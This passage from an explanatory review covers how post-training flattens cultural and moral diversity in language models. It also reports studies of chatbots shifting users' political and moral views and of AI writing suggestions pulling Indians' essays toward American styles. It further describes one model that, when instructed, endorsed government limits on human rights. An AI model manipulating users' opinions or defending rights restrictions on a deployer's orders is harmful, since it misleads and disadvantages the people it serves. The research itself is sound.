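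More importantly, the models always gave their most probable answer. As in Ziaei's study, this can hide disagreement that remains in a model's probabilities. Choosing answers at random according to those probabilities would show whether it does. Ziaei found that random choice restored almost no spread after survey training with DPO, but the result could differ for SFT, which in theory teaches a model the proportions in its data.

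Some of the lost variety may also have been error. Before training, the models' answers varied more but matched people less well, and random answers would score high on diversity too. But humans scored 37.9, so a score near 5 is clearly far too low.

Alignment can also improve on average while getting worse for particular groups. For the Nigerian group that the models represented worst, Qwen 2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training. The researchers describe this as a failure across all the model families, but with the full training data, alignment with this group improved in three of the six models. It got worse in all six only when the training data left out Americans and Australians, which is hard to explain if Western answers are the problem.

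Zhang and colleagues identified the neurons (small units inside the network) that were most active when the models answered the survey questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active before training were still among the most active afterward. They suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that training concentrates cultural knowledge in a small part of the network and may erase what the model knew before. Their measurement can't show whether that knowledge was erased or is just no longer used. Tam also found that the chat version of Llama used largely different components from the base version but could still tell Republican from Democratic tweets.

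### Which kind of flattening each remedy addresses

The remedies mostly target the average answer. The table gives the studies' findings on each of the three changes that make up cultural flattening.

| Remedy | Average answer | Spread within a country | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country in the prompt | Usually closer to that country, especially on religion | Not measured | Changing only the language rarely helps |
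| Preference training for one country | Closer in all five countries tested | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning on the worst-represented groups | Closer for those groups, but others become the worst | Not a target, since the examples contain only the most common answers | Not measured |
| Rewards based on national norms | Closer in all nine countries tested | The rewards favour the majority's answer | Not measured |
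| Fine-tuning on individual people's answers | Closer to individuals on average | Probably smaller | Not measured |

None of these methods has restored the spread of opinion within a country. Most of them train or test a model on a single best answer, and a model can do well on such a test while leaving out minority opinions. Restoring the spread would require scoring a model on the whole distribution of its answers and checking the spread separately.

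There is no evidence of a remedy for the cross-language gap either. A company could make its Japanese and Portuguese answers differ by giving Japanese speakers a model trained for Japan and Portuguese speakers one trained for Brazil. But people in Portugal and Angola would then get answers that reflect Brazilian values by default, and the approach would work even less well for Arabic. Collecting preferences in several languages, as the Community Alignment project did, could let one model learn different defaults, but only if its training kept different speakers' preferences separate.

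## What follows for users, and whether convergence is a harm

Whether developers should try to restore the lost variety depends on how its loss affects users. Researchers have measured some effects on writing and opinion in short experiments, but the most serious one, a gradual loss of moral diversity worldwide, is so far a prediction. People also disagree about whether convergence is bad, since some differences between a model's answers in different languages are hardly worth keeping.

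### Effects on what people write

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether an American company's model makes Indians write more like Americans. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. In four short tasks, participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Fifty-three participants wrote unaided. The other 65 saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

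The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, though nobody had told it to sound American. The first public figure it suggested to Indian users was almost always Western, and never the one the user wrote about.

The researchers measured how similar in meaning the Indian and American essays on each topic were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. They also trained a simple classifier to tell from an essay which country its writer came from. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% over all the tasks, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the classifier could barely distinguish the two groups by those emails.

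Any shared source of text would make people's essays more alike, and essays also became more alike within each country. To measure how far each group moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions made Indians' essays more similar to Americans' unaided essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays more similar to Indians' by 0.12. Part of this difference may arise because the Indians used the model more, with suggestions making up 53% of their text, compared with 42% for the Americans. The researchers argue that heavier reliance is itself a cultural difference, and so part of how the effect works. Their significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

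The content changed in some cases too. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who used them wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. No Indian chose sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, but three did with them. Without suggestions, 54% wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% with them, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of 24 and 36 people. The suggestions also helped both groups finish about a third faster.

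The experiment tested tastes and style, not moral opinions. It also can't show that post-training was responsible, because a base model might suggest pizza and Christmas just as often.

The effect can also go in the opposite direction. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a superior in their own language. The employees wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. The table shows how the count changed from the unaided email.

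| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts from an unfamiliar culture have the greatest influence, but this result mostly follows from how little people edited the drafts. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If everyone sends the draft nearly unchanged, the writing of people whose own style differs most from it will change the most, even if they are no easier to influence than anyone else.

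The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the drafts that differed most in style. When they prompted three models in Japanese instead of English, all three wrote more indirect drafts, so a Japanese employee would usually get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment. The analysis also leaves out the 36% of American and 3% of Japanese participants who didn't ask for both drafts.

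### Effects on what people think

Chatbots instructed to persuade can change political opinions outside the United States. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models tried to persuade British adults to adopt a given position. After a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the chatbots moved voters' ratings of the candidates by ten points on average, compared with about two to four points in the American experiment. However, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign might be different.

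Effects measured in one country may not hold in another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared people in India, Britain and the United States, and found that a model strengthened people's beliefs about policy, finance and health to a significantly different extent in India. Knowing that a model is foreign may do little to protect people from being persuaded by it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's persuasiveness did not depend on whether the researchers introduced it as American or Chinese.

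Still, a model instructed to argue for a candidate is very different from one that answers everyday questions with a slight slant. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examined something closer to ordinary use, but only with Americans. In the study, 200 adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models.

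On a questionnaire afterward, the people who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to their obligations to others than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, and the participants' values had not become detectably more alike. Critics of American individualism would expect a shift in this direction, but Japanese or Nigerian participants might have responded differently. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

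None of these experiments tests the most important claim here, that people in a country such as Jordan come to hold more liberal or more American opinions after using an ordinary chatbot for months.

### Predictions about whole cultures

The prediction that diversity will gradually decline extrapolates these short-term effects to millions of people over many years. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people accept Western-sounding suggestions and publish the resulting text, which developers then use to train new models. Sakai and colleagues add that people who receive more direct emails may come to expect directness and write that way themselves. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) blame the design of chatbots, which present one polished answer in an authoritative voice and so discourage users from considering others.

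Each step is plausible, but the evidence covers only the beginning of the process. The writing experiments measured people's text while the model's words were on the screen, and did not check whether Indian participants still mentioned fewer rituals when they wrote without help a week later. Japanese and American employees have used much of the same software for decades, yet the emails they wrote unaided still differed clearly. Even so, a shift in priorities that fades within minutes could matter to somebody who consults a chatbot before every difficult decision. A loss of diversity would also be hard to undo by the time researchers had proved it.

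### The case that convergence is a harm

One objection is that convergence imposes values on people who never agreed to them. A few companies decide which answers to reward, and people in Amman or Lagos have no say in it.

Defenders can reply that every default imposes some values on users. If a model's Arabic answers matched majority opinion in Jordan, secular Jordanians would get religious advice they hadn't agreed to either. Users who dislike the default can also ask for a different perspective. Critics can answer that Jordanians are at least able to argue with one another about their norms, but have no influence over an American company. Asking for a different perspective also has limited effect, since adding "I am from Jordan" to a prompt changed most models' answers only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues note that writing tools built into email programs usually give users no way to instruct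 the model.

The second objection is that convergence leads to poor advice. A blunt refusal that may be fine in an American office could damage a career in a Japanese one. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers centred mostly on American views even when it had no information about the user's country, and one of its recommendations was to go to church. That advice is more American than liberal, and would be little use to a Hindu in Delhi.

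Knowing local norms may not be enough to give good advice, because advice is rarely neutral. A model could explain how a Japanese manager is likely to take a refusal without recommending deference. But suppose a young woman in Seoul asks whether to move out of her parents' home. An answer that starts with her independence and mentions her parents' wishes at the end leans toward moving out, even if every statement in it is true. Rahman and colleagues make a similar point about answers that look balanced but dwell on one side.

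The third objection is that convergence misleads people who use models to simulate surveys. If a model gives nearly the same answer for every Nigerian, a charity that uses it to plan a health campaign will misjudge the public. Defenders of convergence have little reason to dispute this, since nobody benefits from a false report of what Nigerians believe. They might say that researchers should simulate surveys with a base model, or one trained for the purpose, instead of an assistant. This would help only if those models were accurate, and many people will use an ordinary chatbot anyway because it's easy to get.

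### The case for some convergence

Some people will want a model to defend the same basic rights everywhere. If text in a language often describes homosexuality as a crime or women as inferior, a model that mirrors it faithfully will repeat those views to gay people and women who speak the language, and this kind of cultural diversity hardly benefits them.

Critics can accept this and still object to most of the convergence. A prohibition on torture or forced marriage has no bearing on whether adult children should live with their parents, how much religion matters, or how many immigrants a country should admit. A short list of rights therefore can't justify making answers to these questions alike.

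A model that mirrors the text in a language can also repeat government propaganda. If a government removes criticism from the web and fills the gap with praise, a model trained on the resulting text will learn a distorted picture of the country. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which Google's chatbot Bard (now Gemini) refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. It also gave more false information about the Russian government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. The refusals might come from a filter Google added rather than from Russian training text, but the false information is what one would expect from a model that had learned from propaganda.

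The critics' best answer is that a model should reflect what people believe, not what appears online, and that developers can use surveys to find out. Surveys would reduce the influence of censors and of whoever writes the most. But people who fear their government may not answer honestly, and honest answers would still include the majority's prejudices. Replacing web text with survey data would make the model more representative, but it wouldn't settle which opinions the model should express.

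### Human rights in eight languages

Defenders also argue that people deserve equal treatment whatever language they use. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models provide it. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The restrictions were minor or severe and took place in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. The researchers machine-translated every scenario into seven other languages and asked eleven models for a written opinion. GPT-4.1 then rated each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

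Approval scores for restrictions were lowest in English and Spanish, slightly higher in Romanian, Zulu, Arabic and Russian, and higher still in Chinese and Hindi. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 2.82 in Spanish, slightly on the side of rejection, but 4.6 in Hindi, where its answers usually endorsed the restriction. In Zulu, scores ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of language.

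A high score isn't necessarily bad. The Declaration allows some limits on rights, and a government may have good reason to restrict movement after an earthquake. The models were more willing to accept restrictions after a natural disaster. But we still need to explain why the same restriction should be more acceptable in Hindi than in Spanish. The scenarios mention only "the government" and "people", so they contain no local circumstances that could justify a different verdict. A critic of convergence might say that a Hindi speaker will naturally think of the Indian government, but it isn't clear why this should make a restriction more acceptable.

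The models approved of restrictions more in Hindi than in Russian or Arabic, although most Hindi speakers live in a democracy and many Russian and Arabic speakers live under authoritarian rule. This doesn't fit the idea that models simply copy authoritarian governments. Weaker safety training in some languages might explain part of the pattern. The researchers instructed each model to defend either individual rights or government authority, in English, Romanian and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these instructions most in English, which suggests that its safety training worked best in that language. But averaged over all the models, the instructions changed answers most in English.

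Samway and colleagues didn't survey speakers of the eight languages, so they can't tell whether closing the gap would erase an opinion that Hindi speakers hold or correct a fault. Four people judged 20 of the scenarios, and nine of the eleven models gave written answers that differed significantly from those judgements, mostly because the models approved of more restrictions. But four people can't represent Hindi speakers, let alone speakers of all eight languages. The researchers also translated the models' answers back into English before rating them, and losing an "only if" in translation could make a conditional rejection seem milder.

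The difference could have practical consequences. The researchers mention a court in Shenzhen that uses a language model to help judges draft opinions, and a British trial of models that summarize information about asylum seekers' home countries. If such a system tolerated restrictions more in some languages than in others, people's treatment could depend on the language of their documents. That would be more serious than the differences in warmth that Anthropic found between Claude's Hindi and Russian answers.

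A common standard might not be culturally neutral either. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and social security, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. The Declaration does not rank the two groups. The results only partly support a claim that models enforce an American idea of rights. Putting free speech ahead of social security is a familiar position in American politics, but property was among the rights that models were most willing to restrict.

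### The wife-beating question

Whether a man can ever be justified in beating his wife is a useful test of both positions, because even most critics of convergence wouldn't want a model to adopt the range of opinion on it. At least 27% of Kenyan respondents in the World Values Survey chose something other than "never justifiable", so the models that gave "never justifiable" for every simulated person left out disagreement that exists.

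If a man in Nairobi asks a chatbot whether he may beat his wife, it should say no, as it would to a man in Stockholm. If its answers matched the survey, it would tell at least 27 in every 100 such men that beating a wife could be justified to some degree.

A researcher who asks a model how many Kenyans consider a practice justifiable needs an accurate figure. A researcher who uses the model to simulate a thousand Kenyans also needs the answers to reflect how Kenyans disagree, so the model has to write some answers it would never give as advice.

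Accurate knowledge of people's values also matters for advice. A woman whose husband beats her may ask a model whether to tell his family. Advice that assumes everyone condemns the violence might lead her to confide in people who will take his side. To help her, the advice has to account for that risk and still treat the violence as wrong.

A model can therefore be trained both to condemn wife-beating and to report accurately who approves of it. In the survey simulations, models condemned it even when the task was to represent somebody else's opinion. Critics are right to call this an error, but correcting it doesn't require the model's own advice to vary by country.

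### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to represent more than one point of view. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population do, so that

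P(y | x) = the share of the population that would answer y to question x.

The three kinds of pluralistic model would handle the abortion example differently. Asked in Swedish or Arabic whether abortion can ever be justified, an Overton pluralistic model would give the arguments on both sides in either language. A steerable model would argue as a devout Jordanian might if a user asked it to. A distributional model would answer yes to 80% of Swedish speakers and 20% of Arabic speakers.

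The Overton pluralistic model would score badly on spread, like the chat version of Llama 2, which presented both sides more often than its base version did. It would also have no cross-language gap, although every user would see both sides of the argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long chatbot answers typically contain a few perspectives already, so ordinary post-training may be compatible with this kind of pluralism. A user could still reasonably complain if the answer always put the liberal arguments first or stated them more convincingly.

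Survey simulation needs distributional pluralism, but a model built this way would give strange advice. One in five Swedish users would hear, by chance, that abortion can never be justified, and wouldn't know that others had received the opposite answer. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that such a model will express harmful opinions whenever they are common. They suggest limiting it to reasonable answers, but this would make it useless for studying attitudes to violence in Kenya, because the researcher needs to count the unacceptable answers.

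The complaints about convergence call for different forms, and one of them calls for none of the three.

| Complaint | What would address it | What developers would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A default imposes one set of values | The range of reasonable views, with others on request | Which views are reasonable |
| Advice ignores local norms | Adapting to the user's situation | How to do so without stereotyping |
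| Simulated surveys misstate a population | Matching the population's distribution | Which population, and which survey |
| Rights count for less in some languages | The same limits in every language | Which rights to include |

The Overton approach doesn't avoid the dispute about rights. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The view that wife-beating is sometimes justifiable might qualify on opinion alone, since the more than a quarter of Kenyans who hold it would probably count as a significant part. The definition also allows safety restrictions, and a developer would need one to exclude this view. Somebody still has to decide which views to exclude, and excluding too few creates false balance, in which a fringe opinion appears as respectable as a well-supported one.

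Each form also requires choosing whose judgements count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whom it should represent, which could be all of humanity, a country or a smaller group. A model that matches world opinion could leave out Jordanian views, and one that matches Jordanian opinion could still leave out the views of young women in Amman.

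Developers have several ways to show users a wider range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do so, without combining the answers of several models. Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that displays several personas side by side. They point out that researchers mostly evaluate pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert ratings, which don't show whether ordinary users would read all the perspectives or pick the one they already agree with.

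Adapting on request carries its own risk, because the instructions may come from an employer or government that deploys the chatbot rather than from the user. When Samway and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 27B to defend government authority, its average approval of restrictions on rights rose from 2.27 to almost the maximum of 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. Claude's resistance would protect citizens from a government that wanted a chatbot to defend its restrictions, but it would hinder a researcher who wanted to simulate people who support such restrictions.
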